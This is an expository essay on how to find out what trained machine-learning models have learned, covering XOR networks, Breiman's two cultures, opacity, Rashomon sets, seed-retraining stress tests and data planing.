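# How to find out what a trained model has learned when no pattern was specified in advance

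## What is fixed before training and what is left to the data

Machine learning is a family of methods for building computer programs from examples. To build a program that recognises tumours in scans, an engineer collects thousands of scans, each with its diagnosis, and runs a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose formula until its answers agree with the diagnoses. She doesn't write rules for what a tumour looks like. The formula with its final settings is the trained model, and the mapping it computes from inputs to outputs is the learned function. This function often gives right answers for scans that were not used in training, but the engineer may still be unable to tell which patterns in the scans it depends on. It could depend on the texture of the tissue or on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. These patterns are the model's learned content, and finding out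 what they are is a research problem in its own right.

Statisticians have fitted formulas to data for two hundred years but have seldom met the problem in this form, because they usually choose a model's terms and decide what its parameters mean before they see any estimates. An economist who regresses wages on years of schooling decides in advance that one number will represent the effect of an extra year, and uses the data only to estimate that number. In machine learning, the data determine much more than the size of an effect chosen in advance.

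### How training works

Most of these models are neural networks. A textbook section, *Feedforward Neural Networks*, defines the basic kind as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), in which each function, called a layer, turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces the output, the earlier ones are hidden layers, and each entry in a layer's list is a unit. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function such as max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input.

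Training usually begins with random weights. The designers choose an error measure, a single number for how far the outputs are from the right answers, such as the mean of the squared differences. Gradient descent then lowers this number. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each parameter, which is how fast the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope and repeats this many thousands of times, normally using a small batch of examples at each step. Backpropagation is an efficient way to compute all the slopes at once. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that this procedure is simple enough that students in a first course often have to program backpropagation themselves, and argues that the trained model is the part that is hard to understand.

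A low error on the training examples proves little, since a flexible enough network can memorise them. Developers therefore hold some examples back and measure the error on those. This tests the model's predictions but does not directly show what it has learned, because two models can predict equally well using different patterns.

Developers often train large models in two stages. In pretraining, they use a very large dataset and a task whose answers are already in the data, such as predicting the next word of a text. In fine-tuning, they start from the pretrained weights and continue training on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose, such as answering patients' questions.

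### One function, specified and learned

The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *The XOR Problem*, a university course text, describes it as the simplest Boolean function that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute, and lists the discovery of this limit as one cause of a slump in neural network research from about 1969 to 1986. The function is small enough to work through completely, and Schmidt-Thieme's lecture slides, *Deep Learning*, treat it as a dataset of four rows with mean squared error as the error measure.

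Suppose a statistician fits the linear regression y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ to these rows. The targets are 0 and 1 when x₁ is 0, and 1 and 0 when x₁ is 1, so they average 0.5 in both cases. Changing x₁ therefore makes no difference on average, and the best value of b₁ is zero. The same holds for b₂. The fitted equation predicts 0.5 everywhere, with a mean squared error of 0.25, because the target depends only on how the inputs combine and the equation has no term for that.

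The statistician can fix this by adding the missing term, an interaction, which is the product of the two inputs. The equation y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ then fits all four rows exactly. The statistician could have written down what each coefficient means before the fit. Either input alone raises the output by 1, and the −2 means that switching on one input changes the effect of the other from +1 to −1.

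A network with two hidden units and one output unit has nine parameters, because each of the three units has two weights and a bias. One set of values that works gives the hidden activations h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Target | Regression without interaction | h₁ | h₂ | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
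| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A simplified case shows how gradient descent could arrive at such values. If eight of the nine parameters are held fixed and the output's weight on h₂ starts at −1, the network gets three rows right but returns 1 for the row (1, 1), giving an average error of 0.25. The slope of the error with respect to this weight is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves to −1.25, the wrong output drops to 0.75, and the error falls to about 0.14. Each further step removes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the weight approaches −2. The same principle applies in a real run, where all nine parameters move together from a random start.

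Nobody specified an interaction in advance or gave any of the nine parameters a meaning. In a network this small, one can find a meaning afterwards. The unit h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 cancels the output in that case. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same course, says more generally that hidden units learn a new representation of the inputs, in which the two classes become easy to separate. But the description of h₂ is a finding about one set of weights. Another set, which gives h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, also gets every row right, and it has no weight of −2 and no unit that is active only when both inputs are 1.

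The models differ in their outputs as well as their internal workings. At the point (0.5, 0.5), which is not in the data, the network built on the sum of the inputs returns 1, the network built on their difference returns 0, and the statistician's equation returns 0.5. All three fit the four rows, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. This is a small case of the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well.

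### What the designers still choose

Before training, the designers of a machine learning system choose the inputs, the labels or the prediction task, the error measure, and the hypothesis class, which is the set of functions that training can choose from. In the example, the hypothesis class is every function that some setting of the nine parameters computes. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, presents the method as attractive because the designer has to find the right family of functions but can leave finding the right function within it to training. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) states the corresponding assumption that the chosen architecture can represent the function being sought. Designers also set the step size, the number of steps and other details of the procedure, and these affect which of several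 well-fitting functions training produces.

In supervised learning, every example has a label, which fixes the correct output but not what the model learns in order to produce it. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described a project from the 1970s in which the pattern was only partly specified in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of how often fragments of each weight appear when the compound breaks up. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure, used 25,000 for training and held back 5,000. He studied the hallmarks of chlorine and wrote 1,500 yes–no questions that applied to any spectrum. The training procedure then picked questions and arranged them in a decision tree, a branching series of tests. The tree was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on compounds without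 it.

The label was fixed, and Breiman had also specified the possible patterns, but the data determined which of them the tree would use. Engineers who train a neural network on raw spectra supply the label but no set of possible patterns. In pretraining on text they supply even less, because although predicting the next word is a precise task, almost any regularity in grammar, in facts about the world or in writers' habits could help with it.

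### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman's thirteen years as a consultant led him to divide statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers start by assuming that nature produced the data through a process of a stated form, such as a linear equation plus random noise. They then estimate its parameters and check the result with tests of fit. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it on held-out data. Breiman roughly estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

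Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a specified model describe the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model resembles nature. A linear regression fitted to exclusive-or data gives both inputs a slope of exactly zero, so an analyst who trusted the equation would report that neither input matters, even though the two together determine the output. Tests of fit can miss such errors. When Breiman simulated a regression problem with seven dimensions, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the non-linearity was extreme.

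Breiman's favoured method was the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each grown with some randomness, by majority vote. On some datasets, forests made about half as many errors as a single tree. On a set of breast cancer cases, for example, the error rate was 2.9% for a forest and 5.9% for a single tree. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, and advised his colleagues to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the reasons for it. People who study trained neural networks now work in that order, though not necessarily by choice.

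In one of several replies printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician D. R. Cox preferred to start from a scientific question and wanted each of a model's main parameters to have a clear meaning in the subject being studied. He accepted that a black box might do better at short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But much prediction concerns conditions unlike those that produced the data, such as the future course of a new epidemic, and Cox thought such prediction became increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Brad Efron of Stanford replied that the post office can use any method that reads addresses correctly, but that most statistical surveys aim to identify causes, and that the purpose of science is to find out how black boxes work.

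Breiman agreed with Cox about prediction under changed conditions. He answered Efron that the more accurately a model predicts, the more we can trust the variables it identifies as important. That seems too hasty, because three functions that fit the exclusive-or data with no error give different values at (0.5, 0.5), and Breiman had already pointed out that such ties in accuracy are common.

Twenty years later, Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, sided largely with Cox and Efron. Success on held-out data supports a model only if those data are statistically equivalent to the new cases of interest. Kass considers this assumption reasonable in many business settings but very odd in most scientific ones. He also rejected Breiman's premise that a statistical model must claim to describe the mechanism behind the data; it can instead describe regularity and variation for some purpose. Gelman (2021),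 in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, saw more similarity between the two cultures. Modern methods on both sides estimate many parameters and use some form of regularisation, a penalty or prior that discourages overfitting. Even a logistic regression with several predictors is hard to understand in practice.

Whether a model is specified depends on what the analyst commits to before fitting it, and the form of the equation is a poor guide to that. In one of the 2001 replies, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described a logistic regression with 162 weights that he had fitted to records of borrowers. Only one weight was statistically significant and the confidence intervals were useless, yet the model slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Hoadley could only suggest that some of the variables might be standing in for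 interactions he had left out. Although the equation was typical of the data modelling culture, he had no prior account of what its weights meant.

### What universal approximation theorems guarantee

People often explain the success of neural networks by the universal approximation theorem. Nishijima (2021), in *Universal Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, credits it to Cybenko, Funahashi and Hornik, among others, who independently proved versions for bounded activation functions in 1989. Leshno and colleagues extended it in 1993 to unbounded ones, such as max(0, z). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives the formal version. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer, g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b), that differs from f by less than ε at every point of K, provided that the activation function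 σ is not a polynomial. Here A and C are tables of weights and b is a list of biases. The network can have as many hidden units as it needs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, separates the existence of a good network from the ability of training to find it, and both of these from performance on future data. The nine-parameter network can represent exclusive-or exactly, but training can fail to find that solution. If both hidden units start with negative weights and negative biases, they return 0 for all four inputs. Eight of the nine slopes are then zero, so gradient descent can change only the output's bias, which settles at 0.5, the same answer the failed regression gave.

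A network that approximates a function well can exist even when there are too few samples to find it. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) shows that if all one knows about a function of d inputs is that neural networks approximate it well, any method that works from samples needs on the order of ε⁻ᵈ of them to guarantee an error below ε at every point. With ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, that is around ten billion samples, constants aside. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) notes that the limit remains however fast the approximation improves with network size. These are worst-case results over a whole class of functions, so a method can still succeed on a particular task, but that success must depend partly on the task or the training method, not only on the existence of a good network.

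Some mathematicians have recovered stronger guarantees by specifying most of the network before training. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) presents a "practical existence theorem", under which every network that minimises a certain error measure comes close to the best achievable accuracy on a class of smooth functions. In these networks, training adjusts only the final layer, and the mathematicians design the rest to imitate a known method based on polynomials.

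The universal approximation theorem is little help in finding out what a trained network has learned. It covers every continuous function, including those that fit the training data but are wrong elsewhere, so it can't be used to tell which one training selected.

### What-opacity and how-opacity

Philosophers call a process opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that are relevant to her question. In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge divided the opacity of deep networks into two dimensions, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) presents his division alongside several similar but not equivalent ones. How-opacity is not knowing how training changed the model to produce its result. It can persist even when the training procedure is public and simple, because one still lacks an account of the particular path that training took over millions of small steps. What-opacity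 is not knowing what in the data the model has picked up.

Boge's examples come largely from particle physics. In 2014 Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson trained deep networks and other kinds of classifier to separate simulated collisions of interest from background. Physicists can describe a collision by low-level quantities, which are close to the detector's readings, or by high-level quantities calculated from them, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. The other classifiers did much better when they were given the high-level quantities. The deep networks gained only a little from them, and the researchers concluded that these networks had discovered the same information on their own. The training labels were just "signal" and "background", and nobody had told the networks to calculate anything like a mass.

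Boge counts the two dimensions as independent if researchers can address each by studying variables that refer to different features of the process, and he offers two studies to show that they are. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and the desired output during training. They reported one phase in which the layers gain information about the output and another in which they lose information about the input. The data were dots on a sphere, a stand-in for many possible tasks, so their content did not matter. Later work disputed how general the phases are, but this does not affect Boge's use of the study. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) did not analyze the course of training. They trained networks to detect a hypothetical particle, reweighted the data to remove all information about one physical quantity, and measured how far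 performance fell. In one version of the physics, removing the mass reduced the network's performance to chance. In another, they also had to remove a quantity that reflects the angles at which particles fly off.

The two studies establish that one can make progress on either question while ignoring the other. The answers may still be related, and Boge grants that many methods reduce both kinds of opacity together. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the learned function is a direct product of the learning process, so understanding the process will most likely help in understanding the function too. Boge's point is still useful as a warning that a tool may make a network's computation visible without showing what the network has learned. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, argues that many current explanation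 methods have this limitation.

In 2023, the language model researcher Anders Søgaard proposed a rival division. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters came out of its training data. To find the causes, Søgaard starts with a model that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, and adds one suspect property at a time. Size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, since nobody can keep track of a million nested conditions, but non-linearity and continuous values are not. A model becomes training-opaque when it learns from small batches in an order that affects the result, which can happen even in a network with two parameters. In the exclusive-or network, for example, anyone can trace all four outputs by hand, but nobody can work out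 the training steps from its nine final parameters.

Søgaard also doubts Boge's claim that what-opacity sets deep learning apart from all other scientific models. Boge mainly contrasts deep learning with computer simulations, whose makers begin with a concept of the thing they want to simulate, whereas users of deep learning begin with a concept of the data only. Søgaard observes that experts commonly find inference-opacity in other learning methods too, including support vector machines and stacks of combined models. If what-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity, but he leaves open how.

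Hoadley's regression scores a borrower with a sum that someone could check by hand, so individual decisions are fairly easy to inspect. But even Hoadley could only conjecture which facts about borrowers the 162 weights jointly track. The model therefore has what-opacity even though it has no hidden layers. This is consistent with Boge's distinction but probably refutes his claim that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, so the question of what a model has learned also arises for forests and scorecards.

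## Training the model again to see how much the data leave open

The two exclusive-or networks give the same outputs on all four rows of data but different outputs at a point between those rows. An engineer with a large network cannot list every function that would fit her data, but she can train the network again and see whether it learns a different function.

Suppose she has records of objects with two features, colour (1 for red, 0 for blue) and shape (1 for round, 0 for square). In her training data the features always agree, so every object is either a red circle with the label 1 or a blue square with the label 0. Her model predicts w₁·colour + w₂·shape. This gives 0 for a blue square, which is right whatever the weights are, and w₁ + w₂ for a red circle, which is right whenever the weights add up to 1. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) therefore all have zero error on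 both the training data and held-out data from the same source. For a red square the model predicts w₁, which can be any number.

Training still returns one pair of weights. Gradient descent changes them by equal amounts here, so the pair it reaches depends on the random starting values. A run starting at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one starting at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). If outputs above 0.5 count as a 1, these two runs put red squares in opposite classes.

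In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline (the data, model and training procedure together) underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Even a model whose equations are specified in advance can have this problem. In the standard equations for an epidemic, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give growth of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.45 and D = 4. But the equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 12% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a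 model to simulated early data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D.

The epidemiologist knows what is missing and can look for data on how long patients stay infectious. An engineer whose model has a million unnamed weights doesn't know what the data leave open, so she has to find out by experiment.

### The Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity

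The Rashomon set contains all the functions in a hypothesis class that are nearly as good as the best one. In symbols,

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

where F is the hypothesis class, L(f) is the error of f on the data, f* is the function in F with the lowest error, and ε is the margin that the analyst will tolerate. If half of the coloured objects are red circles, the mean squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²/2. A margin of 0.005 then admits every pair of weights whose sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which is a strip of endless length in the plane of possible weights.

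Predictive multiplicity means that members of the Rashomon set give conflicting predictions for the same case. Equal accuracy does little to prevent it. Two yes–no classifiers that are each 90% accurate will disagree on a fifth of all cases if they never make a mistake on the same one. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for individual patients, though higher-capacity models did so less often.

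*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that "multiplicity" refers to conflicts between models on ordinary data, whereas underspecification often causes trouble only on new kinds of data. In the example of the coloured objects, models whose weights add up to 1 never disagree about a red circle or a blue square, so a check on held-out data would find no multiplicity.

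This also limits which disagreements one can repair. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) reduce disagreement by correcting outliers that none of the good models can predict, fixing local biases using a validation set, and reconciling pairs of models that conflict near a given case. Their methods kept accuracy competitive on several datasets. They probably wouldn't resolve the conflict over red squares, because a validation set from the same source contains none.

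### How to run the test

The engineer keeps the data, the architecture and all the settings fixed and changes only the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. She trains ten or fifty copies and confirms that their held-out scores are nearly equal, since a copy that scores clearly worse lies outside the Rashomon set and isn't evidence of what that set contains.

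She then runs stress tests, with inputs chosen to separate functions that ordinary test data does not distinguish. D'Amour and colleagues describe three designs. A stratified test compares accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test changes the whole test set in a chosen way, for example by adding noise to images or taking them with a new camera. In a contrastive test, the engineer alters a single input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Comparing the model's outputs for a red square and a red circle would be a contrastive test.

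She summarises the outcome with two numbers. The spread is the standard deviation of the copies' stress-test scores, which she compares with the standard deviation of their ordinary scores. The disagreement is the share of inputs on which a pair of copies gives different answers, averaged over all pairs. She needs both because two copies can score 60% each and still fail on different inputs.

A large spread can mislead in two ways. If the copies that do best on the stress test also have the best ordinary scores, they were not really equal to begin with. A rank correlation between the two scores will show this. The spread may also be sampling noise, because scores on a small subgroup vary by chance. To check, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the subgroup labels at random many times and counted how often the shuffled groups produced as much spread as the real ones.

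### What the retrained copies disagreed about

D'Amour and colleagues applied this procedure to image classifiers, to medical systems intended for real use, and to BERT, an early language model. The table gives some of their results, with standard deviations in brackets.

| System | Copies | Ordinary score | Stress test | Result across copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image classifier | 50 | 75.9% correct (0.1) | Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% correct (2.4) |
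| BiT, larger image classifier, fine-tuned again | 30 | 86.2% correct (0.1) | Images with altered contrast | 46.2% correct (1.9) |
| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Reliance on gender | Correlation 0.3 to 0.7 |
| BERT, working out what a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Reliance on gender | Correlation 0.26 to 0.51 |

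On the two image tests, the spread was about twenty times larger than on ordinary images. The average pair of ResNet copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of a set that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Larger scale reduced this disagreement but didn't remove it. Copies of BiT, which was pretrained on about 300 million images, disagreed on 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of the unusual ones.

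The gender tests for BERT used sentences that differ in one word. For each profession, the researchers measured how much more similar the model rated "a doctor is walking" to a sentence about a woman than to the same sentence about a man. They then correlated this gap with the actual share of women in the profession. The correlation was strong in some copies and weak in others, and its strength was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08). A model can therefore do these tasks well without relying heavily on the stereotype. The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed, since copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tended to resemble each other.

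D'Amour and colleagues examined such differences in the hospital system for predicting kidney injury. They trained 15 networks on the records of 703,782 patients, using five seeds for each of three designs. In the test data, they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The timing of records and the choice of tests both depend partly on how a ward organises its work. After these changes, the networks performed worse, and their performance varied more from one network to another. When two networks differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without any record of the time did just as well on ordinary data, so the task did not require the other networks to use it.

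The evidence from a skin-disease classifier is weaker. Among ten copies of the model, accuracy varied more than chance would explain for one skin type (p = 0.03, 798 images), but not clearly for another (p = 0.29, 437 images). The researchers tested several skin types, so one p-value of 0.03 doesn't establish much, and they describe the result as exploratory.

Linear models are affected too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict pressure inside the eye from genes. The models differed in which variant they used from each group of highly correlated genetic variants. All performed about equally on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied far more on participants of other backgrounds, and the ranking in one group hardly predicted the ranking in the other (rank correlation 0.135). Correlated variants play the same role here as colour and shape,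 and being able to see the weight a linear model gives each variant does not prevent the problem.

D'Amour and colleagues regard their results as an underestimate, because in most experiments they changed only the seed. Changing the other training settings, which developers often choose for convenience, might produce more members of the Rashomon set.

### Retrained language models

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, so the models in public collections of retrained models are small by current standards. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds, except for two runs at the largest size whose training error had suddenly jumped.

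The individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which means that two models pick the same option roughly 62% of the time on a four-choice test with evenly spread answers. Some of the disagreement must come from guessing, since small models cannot answer many of the questions, and a guess can change with the seed without any difference in what the models have learned.

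*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared copies of the same models trained with different random seeds. It measured how similar the probabilities were that the copies gave to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), rather than using multiple-choice questions. Early in training, the copies' predictions became more alike as they all learned how frequent each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 of about 143,000, the copies began to use the preceding text and their predictions became much less alike, even though each copy's error kept falling. Predictions from copies of the larger models later slowly became more alike again, but those from copies of the smallest hardly did.

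Agreement between copies also varied by kind of word, which the average doesn't show. After training, the copies agreed well on common words and on grammatical ones such as "the". On rare words they disagreed more than before training, when every copy gave nearly equal probability to every word. The data seem to constrain what these models learn about grammatical words much more than what they learn about rare ones.

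Researchers who retrain a language model with a new random seed can vary the initial weights, the order of the data or both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared these options on a model with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. Five runs are too few to rank the options, but changing either one alone appears to produce most of the variation seen when both change.

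For larger models, repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, with average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Of the two runs with nearly equal scores, one failed to produce an answer in the requested form 10% of the time and the other 3%. All three runs reasoned entirely in Greek. The training therefore fixed the language but left open how reliably the model would finish its answer, though three runs give only a rough idea of the range.

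Conclusions from a single run can be wrong even when they pass a significance test. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model once on each of four amounts of data. Results seemed to improve steadily as the data grew, by the equivalent of 14 test items in 1,000, and one of the steps was statistically significant. When the training was repeated with three new seeds, the averages for the four amounts differed by a single test item. The original confidence interval had allowed for the choice of test questions but not the choice of seed.

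### Choosing one model from many

A large Rashomon set makes it harder to tell what the data imply, but it can also be useful. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that when many models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. Breiman, by contrast, believed that accurate models generally had to be complex.

One can picture the good models as a region in a space of functions. If the region is large, it contains whole balls of functions, such as all those within some distance of a polynomial of degree ten. Any lower-degree polynomials inside such a ball are accurate too. Noise tends to enlarge the region. When outcomes are partly random, models do worse on new data, so analysts switch to a simpler hypothesis class, in which a larger share of the functions perform about equally well.

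The argument requires noisy outcomes and a simple class whose functions come close to those of the complex class. Rudin says most noisy data in tables meet these conditions. Her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s, and no complex method did better than logistic regression. Besides linear models, she counts small decision trees and additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable, as simple. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he considered only linear models and trees that his computers could not fully optimise. Programs can now list the entire Rashomon set for small decision trees, so nobody needs to sample it by retraining.

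Rudin does not extend the claim to images and language, where the input almost completely determines the right answer and large neural networks dominate. She suggests the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. The ResNet copies are some evidence against that explanation, since they disagreed on many ordinary images despite being equally accurate. It seems more likely that the other condition fails, because nobody has found a class of simple functions that comes close to a good image classifier.

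Finding a simple model that is as accurate as the network also does not show what the network learned. The rule "red means 1" fits the coloured objects perfectly but is a poor description of a model with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A hospital that finds a short scorecard as accurate as its network may still do well to replace the network with it.

Experts can also choose among equally good models by adding constraints to training. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Clinicians expect that, all else being equal, survival never improves as cancer stage rises. A neural network and a set of boosted decision trees trained on the same data both broke this rule, in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about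 which features should push the prediction in only one direction, and built the answers into the training of the boosted trees without hurting performance. This is consistent with underspecification, because when many functions perform equally well, a rule can exclude some of them and still leave others.

### When all the copies agree

Copies that agree on a stress test may all have learned the same shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in training but is not the one the designers wanted. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so any copy trained to be as accurate as possible would learn to use them. Pixelation is a milder example. It lowered the average ResNet copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the copies differed from each other by only two or three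 points, so most of the loss was common to all of them.

Retrained copies of a model can share a shortcut even when the data would also support other patterns. Teney and colleagues tested this with collages of four small pictures, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four matched the label, so a network could have used any of them. In each of four tests, only one picture still matched. Among eight networks trained in the ordinary way, the best score was 99.8% when the handwritten digit matched, but 50.0%, no better than chance, when the house number or the vehicle did. The digits were the easiest to learn, and every network relied on them. An engineer comparing these eight networks would have seen near-perfect agreement and missed the three unused patterns.

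Teney and colleagues look for such alternatives by training several networks at once and penalising them for being similar. They compute how fast each network's output changes with each part of the input, which gives a list of slopes for each network, and the penalty pushes different networks' lists towards being perpendicular. In the coloured-objects example the slopes are (w₁, w₂), so the penalty would favour a pair such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), one model for colour and one for shape. With real images, the networks can easily satisfy the penalty by each relying on a few isolated pixels. They therefore add a second penalty that keeps the slopes to directions in which natural images vary. With both penalties, the best of eight networks reached 85.1% on the house numbers and 62.1% on the vehicles, compared with 92.4% and 68.6% for networks trained directly on those tasks.

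Teney and colleagues also define a degree of underspecification. It is the volume of the largest set of models that all have low training and validation error but almost always disagree with one another on new kinds of data, divided by the volume of the hypothesis class. The definition is hard to take literally for yes–no labels, because at least two of any three answers must match, so no more than two models can almost always disagree. In practice, they use the number of dissimilar networks they can train to low error to indicate the degree.

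They applied the method to classifying tissue images as tumour or normal, and tested it on images from hospitals that were not in the training data. They kept the main network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. Ordinary retraining gave 68.4% accuracy at the new hospitals and varied by only 0.1 points between seeds, so the result looked settled. When they trained twelve classifiers with the penalties, the best reached 81.6%. They could not identify the best one from accuracy on the original hospitals, but labels for 1% of the new hospitals' images, fewer than a thousand, were enough.

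Training more copies might not have exposed the gap. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) used pools of 100 retrained models and notes that they include only the part of the Rashomon set that the chosen training procedure can reach. If her procedure always favoured colour, the engineer with the coloured objects could retrain a thousand times and get the same answer for red squares, so she has to test a red square to discover that preference.

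## Finding which parts of the input the model relies on

The engineer knew to test a red square because her model has only two inputs and she knows what both mean. A model that takes a chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 inputs. No single pixel means much, and she may not know which combinations to test. Researchers can remove a quantity from the data and retrain the model, alter one part of an input and see how the output changes, or use the network's gradients to calculate a score for every part at once.

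Researchers often measure a classifier's performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Removing a quantity from the data

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, named the reweighting procedure that Boge cites data planing, after the way a woodworker smooths a board. A physicist starts with signal events, background events and a quantity m that she suspects of separating them. She draws a histogram of m for each set and gives every event the weight

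w(xᵢ) = 1 / (C · p(mᵢ)),

where p(mᵢ) is the height of that set's distribution at the event's own value of m, and C is a constant common to both sets. Suppose that 400 signal events have a mass near 1,000 GeV (a unit physicists use for energy and mass) and 10 have a mass near 600. She weights each of the 400 by 1/400 and each of the 10 by 1/10, so that both bins have a total weight of 1. Once she has done the same for the background, m has a flat distribution in both sets and no longer helps to separate them.

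She then trains a new network on the weighted events. If its AUC is still above 0.5, something else separates the sets, so she picks a second quantity and planes both together. She stops when the AUC reaches 0.5.

Chang and colleagues first tested planing on artificial points with coordinates x, y and z. The background was uniform. The signal was denser inside a circle in the x–y plane, and its density changed steadily with z. A deep network had an AUC of 0.812, and a network with no hidden layer, which can only use a weighted sum of the inputs, had 0.613. After planing the distance from the circle's centre, both scored 0.610, so the information that remained was linear. After planing z as well, they scored 0.500 and 0.508.

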